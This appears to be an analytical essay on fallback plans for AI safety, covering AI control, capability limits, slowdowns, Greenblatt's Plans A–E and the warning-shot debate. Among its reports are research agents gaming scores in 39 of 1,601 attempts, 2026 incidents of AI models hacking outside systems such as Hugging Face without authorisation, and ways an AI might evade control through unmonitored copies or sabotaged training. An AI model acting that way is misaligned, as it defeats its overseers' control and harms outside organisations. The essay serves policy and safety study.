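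Bostrom's model and Carlsmith's calculation both leave out the difficulty of getting everyone to stop and the power that an enforcement body might gain. Their answers about how long a delay should last therefore apply only to a delay without those problems.

### Leaving the research to AI

A delay makes AI safer only if somebody uses the time to reduce the risk. Human alignment researchers are few and work slowly, so Carlsmith expects that relying on them alone would require a very long delay if the problem is hard. He would rather have AI do much of the research, because a developer can run many copies at once and they work much faster than humans.

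The best evidence for this plan comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had teams of five AI agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, try to fix one alignment failure at a time in a small open-weight model. The ten failures included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user who is wrong). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score from several public tests. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours. A method got no credit if it failed to improve results on every test or clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

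The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also improved results on a test the agents did not know about and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for the same tests. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents overtook the best human idea for each failure after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. But an agent cost only about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

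In another experiment, a weaker model worked on a stronger one, which is closer to what developers would need during a delay. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. The improved model scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for 60 hours of work, but the audit covered only the ten failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

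The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts, but they warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection and that a more determined AI might manipulate the tests themselves. A developer using such an AI would have to rely on AI control to get honest research from it.

The study is also limited to problems that researchers already know how to measure. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. If each method took a week to test instead of half an hour, five agents would need about seven months to test 150. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure. A delay would help by giving slow experiments time to finish.

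### Who decides what research is worth doing?

AI is much less reliable when it judges research without a test score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher and 50% for guessing. Most other models did about as well as guessing.

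With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test is weak evidence of which model is best. Agreement among the researchers was also low, at 53% before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only pairs with a clear difference in score and judgements the researchers felt confident about. The test measures whether a model shares experts' opinions, which could be wrong. Even so, it gives developers little reason to let AI choose the direction of safety research on its own.

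AI research in general shows a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers people published in 2026. Expert reviewers, who did not know which were which, thought the AI proposals were furthest behind on chance of success. The models could find the topics people were working on but rarely came up with their specific approaches.

Bad judgement could be very dangerous at the end of a delay, when someone has to decide whether the next AI is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that AIs doing alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them was scheming. Training rewards research that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that survive are likely to be the ones reviewers are worst at spotting. Copies of the same model also tend to make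 the same mistakes, so ten studies that agree may be little stronger evidence than one. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment people might discover the error only after releasing a misaligned AI.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers must train AI to do this kind of work reliably the first time, and that nobody yet knows how. Until someone does, people have to check the most important judgements themselves. AI will probably produce research much faster than people can check it, so how fast they can check may determine how long a delay needs to be.

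### Making people smarter first

Yudkowsky and Soares would use a delay to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the enhanced people. According to Bostrom, they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered supergeniuses.

Carlsmith expects any enhancement of biological brains to take more than a decade. Researchers would have to make the technique work and create the enhanced people, who would then have to solve alignment at the speed of a biological brain. If the technique worked only on embryos, those people would first have to grow up, and AI could not shorten that wait, although it could speed up the biological research.

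Delay would considerably harm people alive today, but not necessarily enough to rule it out. By Carlsmith's figures, if a ten-year pause began with a 20% AI risk, lowering that risk by less than one percentage point would make the pause worthwhile for humanity's future. To be worthwhile for people alive today, it would have to lower the risk by about seven points. Brilliant researchers might well achieve that. The larger problem is keeping the pause going until they are ready.

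Emulating whole human brains on computers could avoid some of these delays. Developers could copy an emulated researcher and speed it up, just as they can with an AI. Carlsmith thinks the technology is quite far away, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a much bigger effort could make a large difference. Advanced AI could help too, though biological experiments would still take time. Carlsmith expects AI capable of alignment research to arrive before brain emulation, and he thinks making that AI safe and useful is more promising.

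Enhanced people would not necessarily be safe either. Power helps with most goals, whether human or AI, and a small group of people far more intelligent than everyone else could be hard to stop. Emulation could copy a particular person's motives as well as their abilities, so people might know fairly well whom they were trusting. But the copy would have to be extremely accurate, and society would have to decide how to treat it.

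### What the bought time would be like

Christiano expects a delay to last months or years, not decades. In *Returning to ARC*, he argues that this time would be hard to use. AI would speed up many parts of life at once, and immediate threats would take up much of people's limited attention. AI would help with research, but its strategic and conceptual work might still look better than it was. Running many more copies of the AI would not fully make up for the short time available, since some steps have to wait for others. People might also be unable to trust an AI's solution in an unfamiliar field because they would take too long to understand it.

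Recent tests support part of this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. AI available during a later delay would probably be better than the AI of November 2026, but AI good enough to replace human researchers entirely would probably also be more dangerous.

Christiano rejects the idea that today's researchers should only try to buy time and leave the thinking to people who will have better AI. He thinks researchers can do much of the conceptual work now, because they already have a fairly good idea of what the dangerous systems will look like. In 2016 he described how powerful AI might work, and he thinks his description fits the AI of 2026 well. He expects the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI to be no larger than those since 2016. In his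 view, a model that would try to take over a government could simply be a smarter version of one that hacks into Hugging Face to get a reward.

Christiano and Bostrom differ most here. Bostrom expects a brief pause to work well because safety research would speed up dramatically once researchers had the real system. Christiano would not count on the failure of today's methods to show people how to fix them. He has an interest in this conclusion, since his post also advertises jobs at an organisation that works on such fixes in advance. One good prediction from 2016 is also limited evidence about the next few years.

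But preparation would be useful even if Bostrom is right. The burst of progress he describes is fastest in the first 3.6 months, and researchers could easily lose most of that time if they first had to decide which experiments to run, secure computers to run them on and work out how to check what the AI told them.

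## How do the requirements of the fallbacks differ?

An alignment method that met all three of Christiano's requirements would let a careful developer build safe AI almost regardless of what anyone else did. Every fallback gives up at least one requirement, so people have to supply something else in its place.

| Fallback | Requirement it gives up | What people must know about the AI | Who must cooperate | How capable the AI may become | How long it can last | What failure looks like |
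|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI control | Scalable, and some of competitive | The most harm it could do if it tried | The developer's own staff and managers | Up to the control ceiling | Months if AI improves quickly, decades if it stops | The AI gets past the safeguards, or people trust research that is wrong |
| Capability limits | Competitive and scalable | What it can do even after retraining, and what level is dangerous | Governments for a compute cap, all similar developers for a missing skill | Up to the limit | Months if one company acts alone, years for a cap | The AI has the ability anyway, or a rival releases one that does |
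| Narrow systems | Competitive, wherever general agents work better | That it lacks broader abilities, or that nobody is running it as an agent | Everyone able to build a general agent | Very capable in one field, or general but not autonomous | Until someone builds dangerous agents | People turn a tool into an agent |
| Slowdown | Competitive, while secure and scalable wait | When the next AI is safe enough to build | The leading companies, and for a long delay the US and China | Today's level, or a ceiling that rises slowly | Months alone, perhaps a decade or two by treaty | Someone cheats, or the deal collapses into a faster race |

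### What takes the place of each requirement

Christiano wanted a competitive method partly because it would remove most of the need to coordinate. Capability limits, narrow systems and slowdowns all put developers at a disadvantage, so they prevent a takeover only if rivals accept the same disadvantage or somebody forces them to, which is a political problem rather than a research problem.

With a scalable method, developers don't have to know when to stop making models more capable. Control does not scale, so a developer that relies on it has to estimate the control ceiling, the capability level above which control no longer works, and keep its best model below it while customers and investors ask for a better one. This requires technical skill to estimate the ceiling, willpower to stay below it, and usually some assurance that competitors will do the same.

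Every fallback still requires some security. Control can work with a model that might behave terribly on some input, but the monitors and networks around it have to withstand an intelligent adversary. Treaty inspections have to withstand a government that wants to cheat and has an intelligence service to help it.

Political problems have an advantage over alignment because people have solved similar ones before, and inspectors can count chips much more easily than anyone can read an AI's motives. But a political solution needs constant maintenance, whereas developers could keep using a scalable alignment method indefinitely. At the collapse rate the AI Futures Project estimates, its proposed deal would have only about a 27% chance of lasting twenty years in good condition.

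### How the fallbacks depend on one another

Control works only up to a certain level of capability, and a slowdown can keep AI at that level. The AI Futures Project's Plan A combines the two. Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the plan pauses AI at the level of top human experts because control would not work on a superintelligence. A company with a three-month lead could not stay at that level for years, but two governments that verify each other's data centres might.

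A slowdown also makes control more effective. In a race, a developer might switch to AI that reasons in a form people cannot read if that made it more capable. Under Plan A, nobody has a reason to rush into this, so monitors can keep reading the AIs' reasoning. AIs from different companies and countries also watch one another, so they are less likely to all share a blind spot. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that smuggling out an AI's weights would take decades. A company in a close race would struggle to take such precautions.

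Control in turn helps the slowdown by making it safer to use advanced AI for alignment research. Without some kind of progress, a slowdown only postpones the danger. Alexander thinks the two countries should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two, before it collapses or before hidden chips and better algorithms undermine it. If the research has not succeeded by then, the slowdown and the control measures could fail at about the same time.

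Relying on narrow systems depends on limiting general ones, because narrow systems don't stop a competitor from selling autonomous agents. To enforce those limits, governments would need roughly the same inspections and chip records as they would for a slowdown. A compute cap that every country obeys is itself one kind of slowdown. Narrow systems could make such limits easier to accept, since people would still get better medicines and weather forecasts while they waited for general AI.

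A developer acting alone can therefore do more with control than with the other fallbacks, which become less useful as cooperation decreases.

### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, sorts plans by how much political will they require. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five situations, from a world that takes the danger very seriously to one that hardly reacts.

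| Plan | Who acts | Lead time for safety work | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, in close cooperation | 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Secure a lead and concentrate on safety |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Spend its lead on a quick and perhaps "janky" handoff |
| D | A small team inside an AI company | Little or none | Use limited compute to get safety research out of AI and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
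| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to create more political will |

Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The reasoning is that political will gives people time to do safety work before they have to trust very capable AI. These percentages are personal judgements that can't be checked against past cases, because nobody has observed an AI takeover.

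Greenblatt later helped to write *AI 2040*, which has a similar but not identical set of plans. Its authors disagree widely about the risks. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at about 20% if the leading company uses its lead to work on safety, while Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at roughly 70%. If companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety, Greenblatt's estimate is 45% and Kokotajlo's is 90%. Even for the international deal, individual estimates range from 19% to 30%, well above the 7% that Greenblatt gave for his own Plan A in 2025.

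They agree much more about how the plans rank. Eli Lifland, who wrote the comparison of plans for *AI 2040*, is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that the deal is substantially better than a race or a short delay. Lifland's estimates also suggest that political will would provide much more than extra time. The period between AI that automates coding and AI capable of a takeover is about six times as long under the deal as in the race, but researchers do about a million researcher-years of safety work in that period, compared with 200 in the race, because far more people work on it. Lifland estimates that these differences lower the risk of takeover from 75% to 28%, a large improvement that still leaves a terrible risk.

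Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly try to advance Plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies therefore matter a great deal. Plan A is by far the safest, but a plan's importance also depends on how likely the world is to need it. Hamamoto reports that Greenblatt gives the race a 28% chance of happening, and that all five authors who made estimates consider it the most likely path. If safety teams could cut the 45% takeover risk in that race by a tenth, the overall risk would fall by 0.28 × 4.5, or about 1.3 percentage points. If Plan A has a 10% chance of happening and a 7% risk of takeover, making it perfectly safe would lower the overall risk by only 0.7 points.

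Work that makes Plan A more likely could reduce risk more than either. On the same figures, each percentage point of probability shifted from the race to Plan A lowers overall risk by 0.38 points. A political campaign would therefore have to make Plan A about three points more likely to match the safety teams' 1.3 points. Nobody knows which is easier, so Greenblatt's estimates alone cannot justify concentrating on C and D.

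### Preparing for one plan can spoil another

The preparations for these plans differ and sometimes conflict, which makes it harder to prepare for all of them at once. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), where SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", distinguishes working for a global pause from spending a lead. A global pause requires public concern, well-informed politicians and technology for verifying a treaty. Spending a lead requires the companies most worried about alignment to be ahead, have excellent safety teams and actually slow down when the time comes.

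Alexander would work as hard as possible for the pause and keep the other plan as a backup. He objects to the demand that careful companies stop at once and their employees resign, because if the race continued without them, nobody careful would have a lead to use. In his view, people who make this demand are giving up the backup for at best a tiny increase in the chance of a pause.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies that Alexander's backup is functionally almost the same as the openly nationalistic case for racing. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys build dangerous AI as fast as they can so that they have time to make it safe before somebody worse catches up.

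Buterin is right that a company has to race before it has a lead that lets it slow down. Alexander's plan differs from ordinary racing because the company eventually does slow down. But the AI Futures Project does not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone to reduce the risk. A published stopping rule that an outside auditor could check would make the plan more credible.

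### Why a plan with many conditions is fragile

Dickens (2026) makes the more general criticism in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* that many safety plans are depth-first, meaning that each step relies on the one before, so a single false assumption can ruin the whole plan. His example is the approach that Shah and colleagues published for Google DeepMind in April 2025, though he calls it the best plan from any frontier company that he knew of.

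He lists eight conditions for it to work. AI has to improve at a fairly predictable pace, and Google needs enough time to respond to each new capability. Somebody has to know what level of capability is dangerous, and tests have to reveal when a model has reached it. The AI that Google uses for alignment research must be aligned, or its misalignment must be easy to spot, or people must be able to supervise it anyway. This AI must be too weak to threaten humanity, but alignment must be a problem that AI short of superintelligence can solve. Google also has to give this research enough computing power instead of using it for something more profitable.

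If the eight conditions are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. With 95% for each, it is about 66%. For the whole plan to have a 90% chance, each condition would need almost 99%.

In practice, the conditions are related. A company careful enough to measure dangerous capabilities well is also more likely to spend its computing power on alignment. If all eight conditions always held or failed together, the plan would work 90% of the time, so the 43% may be too pessimistic. But 90% is generous for some of the conditions. Today's models are bad at judging which safety research is worth doing, so it is doubtful that slightly better models could solve alignment.

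A plan can still be useful when some of its conditions aren't met. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who at first felt that "too many low probability things have to go right" for the AI Futures Project's deal to work, but came to think it was a good plan for a very hard problem. In the same collection, Greenblatt says the deal would still be useful if governments carried it out only partly or fairly badly, because verification and strong transparency would achieve a lot by themselves.

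Dickens wants companies and governments to write breadth-first plans, in which some measures still work if the assumptions behind others are false. Google's two lines of defence already do this to a small extent. Dickens also wants companies to publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails, and wants the law to require separate plans for different speeds of AI progress.

Dickens notes that counting a plan's conditions is only a rough guide to its chance of success, which depends on the probability that they are all true. He reads Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher's analysis of governance strategies as implying that a worldwide halt depends on the fewest conditions. But a halt requires rival governments to agree to stop. If the chance of that is 10%, a halt is less likely to succeed than a plan with eight conditions that each have a 90% chance of being true.

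### Backups that fail together

A backup is most valuable if it still works when the main plan fails. Suppose that each of four fallbacks has a 50% chance of preventing a takeover, and that any one of them would be enough. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 94%. But suppose there is a 30% chance of a race so intense that none of them works. For each fallback to still have a 50% chance overall, it must work about 71% of the time when there is no such race. Even if their failures are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one works falls to about 70%.

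| Number of fallbacks | Chance that at least one works if failures are independent | Chance if an intense race defeats them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 64% |
| 3 | 88% | 68% |
| 4 | 94% | 70% |

In the last column, a third and a fourth fallback together add only about five percentage points, and adding more could never raise the total above 70%. Exceeding that limit would require making an intense race less likely. If the chance of such a race fell from 30% to 15%, two fallbacks would do better than four do at 30%.

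A race could make all four fallbacks fail. It gives developers a reason to loosen control measures that slow them down, to leave dangerous skills in their models and to sell agents instead of tools, and it makes governments less willing to join a slowdown.

Poor measurement of capabilities is another shared cause of failure. A developer that underestimates its model may use control measures that are too weak, wrongly conclude that the model lacks a dangerous skill, or mistake a general system for a narrow one. Under an international deal, regulators who relied on the same measurements could raise the ceiling too soon.

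If dangerous AI could be trained on a few chips, this would undermine control and narrow systems as well as caps and treaties. Most of the people who could then build such an AI would never have heard of AI control, and nobody could stop them from building general agents.

It therefore makes sense to choose fallbacks with different weaknesses. Control depends on accurate estimates of what a model can do. A limit on training compute depends mostly on finding and counting chips, so it could still work when those estimates are somewhat wrong, if governments set it well below the level they believe is dangerous. Control does not require a treaty, so a developer can keep using it after one collapses, as long as its AI stays below the capability ceiling for control.

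Even this kind of variety helps less when one fallback depends on another. In Plan A, control must hold during the slowdown, the slowdown must last until the research is finished, and the research must succeed. If each has an independent 70% chance, the chance of all three is about 34%. Because the plan needs all three, describing them as layers of defence would make it look much safer than it is.

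### Which fallback suits which situation?

Governance researchers compare three broad strategies. Governments can regulate AI step by step, with other countries where possible. They can put national resources behind building aligned AI first, in the hope of using it to protect everyone else. Or they can seek a worldwide halt. The best choice depends largely on how hard alignment is and how soon dangerous AI will arrive.

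Step-by-step regulation is suitable if alignment is fairly easy and dangerous AI is decades away, because developers can find and fix problems as they arise. If alignment is fairly easy but dangerous AI is only a few years away, rules may come too late to stop a careless rival, so the case for racing is stronger. Racing is pointless if alignment is very hard, since it does not matter who builds an AI that nobody can control. A halt is then the best choice, unless dangerous AI is so far away that regulation and research have time to catch up.

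Uncertainty about how hard alignment is favours a halt more than these separate cases suggest. Suppose that careful development goes well 90% of the time if alignment is fairly easy and 10% of the time if it is very hard, while an attempted halt goes well 60% of the time in both cases. The halt is then better if there is more than a 37.5% chance that alignment is very hard, so it can be the better choice even if alignment is probably fairly easy. If the halt goes well only 40% of the time, the threshold rises to 62.5%, and a halt that stops only the careful developers could be worse than no halt.

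Hamamoto reports that the AI Futures Project sees the choice between its deal and a full halt in much the same way, as depending on how long an agreement between the United States and China would last and how hard alignment is. The group prefers its own deal because it expects a halt to collapse within about a decade. Until then, alignment researchers would have only older AI to study, so the race would resume with less safety progress.

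Since people will learn more about how hard alignment is, it also matters how easily they can change strategy. Governments can tighten regulation until it becomes a halt, but a country that has spent years racing for dominance will find it hard to win its rivals' trust. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work, because he expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. But he told Mowshowitz's readers that the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development, which he thinks has a chance of succeeding.

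The same considerations suggest where each fallback fits best.

| Situation | Best fit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is moderately hard, with little time or cooperation | AI control, plus whatever lead a developer will spend | Leads last only months |
| Alignment is moderately hard, and governments cooperate | A slowdown in which controlled AI does safety research | The research has to finish before the deal collapses |
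| Alignment is very hard, and governments cooperate | A long halt, with narrow systems providing some of the benefits | Better algorithms make the halt harder to enforce every year |
| Alignment is very hard, with little time or cooperation | None | Control fails before anyone solves alignment |
| The main danger is human misuse of a specialist skill | Removing that skill from general models | Other developers may leave it in |

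When alignment is very hard and there is little time or cooperation, better safeguards can delay a takeover but probably cannot prevent one. Greenblatt's advice for Plan E, to focus on creating political will, makes the most sense in this case, because a long halt would require more cooperation.

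## Does early work on fallbacks undercut ambitious alignment research?

Monitoring systems, chip inspections and treaties all take time to put in place, so people have to start on them before they know whether ambitious alignment will succeed. Some researchers worry that this early work makes success less likely. It could take money and talent away from alignment, or make companies and governments feel safer than they are. It could prevent the minor disasters that would have persuaded politicians to act. And if AI seems safe enough to use, companies may build more powerful AI sooner, which would leave alignment researchers less time.

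Most of the debate is about AI control, because control lets a developer keep building AI. A slowdown is less likely to undercut ambitious research, since it gives researchers more time.

### Diverted money and talent

A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* tried to calculate what is lost by working on control, using John Wentworth's two stages, early AI and then superintelligence. If early AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence has a 99% chance, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%.

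The commenter assumed that a billion dollars would roughly double the odds of surviving whichever stage it was spent on, where the odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Spending it on control would halve the early risk to 5% and raise the overall chance of survival to 0.95%. Spending it on alignment would cut the later risk to 98% and raise the overall chance of survival to 1.8%.

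A billion dollars therefore raises the chance of survival by 0.9 percentage points if spent on alignment, but by only 0.05 if spent on control. The commenter still thought both were excellent value. Among 8 billion people, 0.05 points is 4 million lives saved on average, or $250 per life. But this justifies spending on control only if the billion is extra money. If it would otherwise have gone to alignment, the chance of survival ends up 0.85 points lower.

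The answer changes if superintelligence is much less dangerous than this. The last column of the table uses a later risk of 5%.

| | Overall survival if later risk is 99% | Overall survival if later risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No extra work | 0.9% | 85.5% |
| Double the odds of surviving early AI | 0.95% | 90% |
| Double the odds of surviving later AI | 1.8% | 88% |

If s is the chance of surviving a stage, doubling the odds of survival multiplies s by 2/(1 + s), which is almost 2 when s is 1% but only 1.05 when s is 90%. If both kinds of work are equally easy, the next dollar should therefore always go to the more dangerous stage. The dispute depends largely on whether early AI or superintelligence is more dangerous, and no experiment has settled that.

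The answer also depends on what the money can buy. Redwood Research thinks control needs no fundamental breakthrough, whereas nobody knows whether a billion dollars would help much to align a superintelligence. With a later risk of 99%, though, money spent on control does as much good as money spent on alignment only if the alignment money raises the odds of success by about 5% instead of doubling them.

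Finally, the model omits Shlegeris's point that control would also protect alignment research from sabotage. For control spending to match alignment spending in the first example, this protection would have to cut the later risk from 99% to about 98.1%. That is nearly as large a cut as alignment spending achieves directly, so the sabotage that control prevents would have to be a large part of the problem.

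Even someone who thinks alignment work is clearly better should usually fund some control work, because the first few projects in a field tend to achieve more than the hundredth. Suppose four times the money buys twice the progress. If alignment is twice as promising as control at equal funding, the best split is 80% for alignment and 20% for control, and 20% is the share Shlegeris mentioned. The 8:1 ratio another researcher recommended is best if alignment is about 2.8 times as promising, so people who argue about these budgets may disagree less than they seem to.

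Talent is harder to divide between fallbacks and ambitious alignment research than money is. Control needs people who can secure servers and build monitors, and few of them would otherwise be inventing new theories of alignment. Ambitious research would lose much more if one of the handful of researchers who have come up with original approaches moved to control.

Control is also not the main competitor for that talent. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that the large majority of current alignment research tries to influence how models generalise, prevent malicious behaviour or detect misalignment. Control falls mostly under preventing malicious behaviour. Ambitious theoretical work would still be a small field if nobody worked on control.

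Companies could avoid much of the conflict by paying for control out of their AI development budgets, as they do for ordinary computer security. Charities that fund safety research could then focus on work that companies have no commercial reason to fund.

### False reassurance

A fallback could weaken ambitious research without taking any money from it, if having one made people try less hard. Psychologists have seen this happen in individuals. In *How Backup Plans Can Harm Goal Pursuit* (2016), Jihae Shin and Katherine Milkman asked people to unscramble sentences and promised a reward, such as a free snack, to those who did well. Some participants first had to think of other ways to get free food in case they failed. These participants did worse at the task, and follow-up experiments suggested that making a backup plan had made them want to succeed less.

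These experiments are weak evidence about AI safety. The task was short and the reward was small. Free food from somewhere else is also a nearly perfect substitute for a free snack, so participants lost very little if they failed. No fallback is nearly as good a substitute for alignment. Even under the AI Futures Project's international deal, Eli Lifland puts the risk of takeover at 28%. In the experiments, the same person also made the backup plan and did the task, whereas the people who design chip inspections and those who do alignment research are mostly different.

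The managers of an AI company are more like Shin and Milkman's participants. They decide whether to wait until their alignment team is satisfied with a model, and good monitoring gives them a reason not to wait.

Studies of geoengineering are more relevant to how the public and politicians might react. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counteract global warming. Critics feared that the prospect of a technical fix would weaken support for cutting emissions. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Christine Merk and colleagues tested this by letting more than 650 people spend money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those who had first learned about cooling the planet with particles in the stratosphere offset more than those who had not, apparently because they saw the technology as a threat.

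Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found some evidence for the critics' fear in a 2017 survey of 984 American adults. Reading about some ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air made climate change seem less threatening to participants, which in turn reduced their support for policies to cut emissions. Reading about planting forests did not have this effect.

A fallback may make people take the alignment problem more seriously if it frightens them, and less seriously if it reassures them. AI control could have either effect, depending on what companies tell the public. People would probably be alarmed if a company announced that it was using an AI that might be plotting against it, but probably not if it announced only that its safeguards had worked.

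Both studies measured ordinary people's immediate reactions, so they can't show whether a government would cut a research budget years later. But they suggest that reassurance is avoidable. A developer that relies on control can publish the level of capability at which it expects its safeguards to stop working, and what it will do before its models reach that level.

### Suppressed warning shots

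Jan Kulveit made a different argument in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (March 2025), suggesting that control could prevent warning shots, which are incidents serious enough to change policy but not so serious that people can't recover. He presented this as mostly a guess about how events will unfold.

In Kulveit's view, control makes little difference if alignment is going reasonably well. If it is going badly, control removes the medium-sized incidents, leaving minor ones that nobody acts on and, eventually, a full takeover.

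Kulveit points out that society already has many defences against anyone who tries to seize power. Overthrowing the Chinese government, for example, would be very hard. An AI weak enough for a company's safeguards to stop would therefore usually have failed anyway, but in public. If the company stops it first, the public may get only a bland statement that the safety systems performed as designed. Kulveit compares this with aviation, where the industry knew about many faults but governments acted only after fatal accidents.

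Kulveit also compares control to a dam that holds back the floods that come every one, five or ten years, but not the fifty-year flood. People who feel safe build closer to the river, so the big flood does more damage. Suppose that over fifty years a village would lose ten houses to small floods and ten to a big one. A dam would save the first ten, but total losses would rise if it led people to more than double the number of houses that the big flood can reach. Kulveit does not estimate how strongly people would respond to control.

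Kulveit made this comparison in reply to a commenter who thought it wrong to knowingly let a medium-sized catastrophe happen. He added that he was not asking anyone to deliberately create warning shots. The commenter accepted this but replied that Kulveit was still asking people not to prevent them. The commenter said that refusing to build the dam means letting today's houses flood because one expects people to make a mistake later, which is a fair description of what Kulveit's argument implies.

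Ryan Greenblatt takes the concern seriously but doubts that it makes control harmful overall. Kulveit's argument requires incidents that control would prevent, that would provoke a strong response, and that carry little risk of takeover. Greenblatt thinks such incidents are rare, because a capable AI that wanted power would have little reason to cause obvious damage before it had a good chance of taking over. It could instead run an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company or sabotage the training of later models. The public would not see either, so if the company didn't catch the AI, probably nobody would.

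Kulveit expects even quite clever AIs to make mistakes when they try to hide, and he expects incidents of every size. He also doubts that it helps much if only the company finds out. He asked whether any company would shut down after catching its new model sabotaging its work.

Greenblatt asked whether Kulveit would favour letting everyone download the weights of an AI able to automate whole fields of research. Releasing the weights could also produce alarming incidents and might lead the world to handle AI more sensibly. But Greenblatt expects it would kill a great many people and make a slowdown almost impossible.

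How much risk a warning shot is worth depends on how people react to it. Suppose an early AI is about to attempt something that control would stop. With control, the later risk of takeover is 40%, so the chance of avoiding takeover is 60%. Without control, the attempt leads to a takeover with probability q, but otherwise it alarms governments enough to cut the later risk to 30%. The chance of avoiding takeover is then (1 − q) × 70%, which is higher than 60% only if q is below about 14%. If governments react weakly and the later risk falls only to 38%, q has to be below about 3%.

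This calculation leaves out the people the incident would harm, and it assumes that nobody learns anything from an attempt that control measures stop. Both simplifications favor Kulveit's argument.

### How governments responded to the 2026 break-ins

The break-ins of 2026 are a rough test, since better containment would have prevented most of them. They were mild compared with what Kulveit had in mind, but they happened outside the companies, and the public learned about them.

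The European Union's response has the clearest link to the incidents. The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the Hugging Face break-in and Claude's unauthorised access to three other organisations, after judging the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the request, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises that report. The Office had gained its enforcement powers only in August, so without that new law the same incidents might have led to a much weaker response.

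*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin as early as December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies, since lawyers disagree about how far it reaches (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

In the United States, the break-ins were one of several causes. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited them when they pressed for a vote on a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They argued in a letter that hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. But in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) dates several new efforts to the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about existential risks.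 Those warnings also revived older proposals, including a mandatory "kill switch".

Congress did little with this momentum. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November election, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. In September, the Senate blocked Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). A Republican objection then stopped an AI safety bill from Senator Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Talks between Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a bipartisan bill had also stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

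The White House chose self-regulation. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) presents the voluntary accord of September 2026 as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. The one-page accord, which Trump described as "morally binding", calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators. The link to the break-ins is Basu's interpretation, though a plausible one.

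Concern has not faded since then. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI. Members of Congress are preparing for the session that starts in January. But people worry about AI's effects on children and copyright, among other things, so the poll does not show how much the break-ins mattered.

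These events support Kulveit on one important point. Public incidents moved officials when knowledge inside the companies had not. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Google knew about its own break-ins for weeks before the public did.

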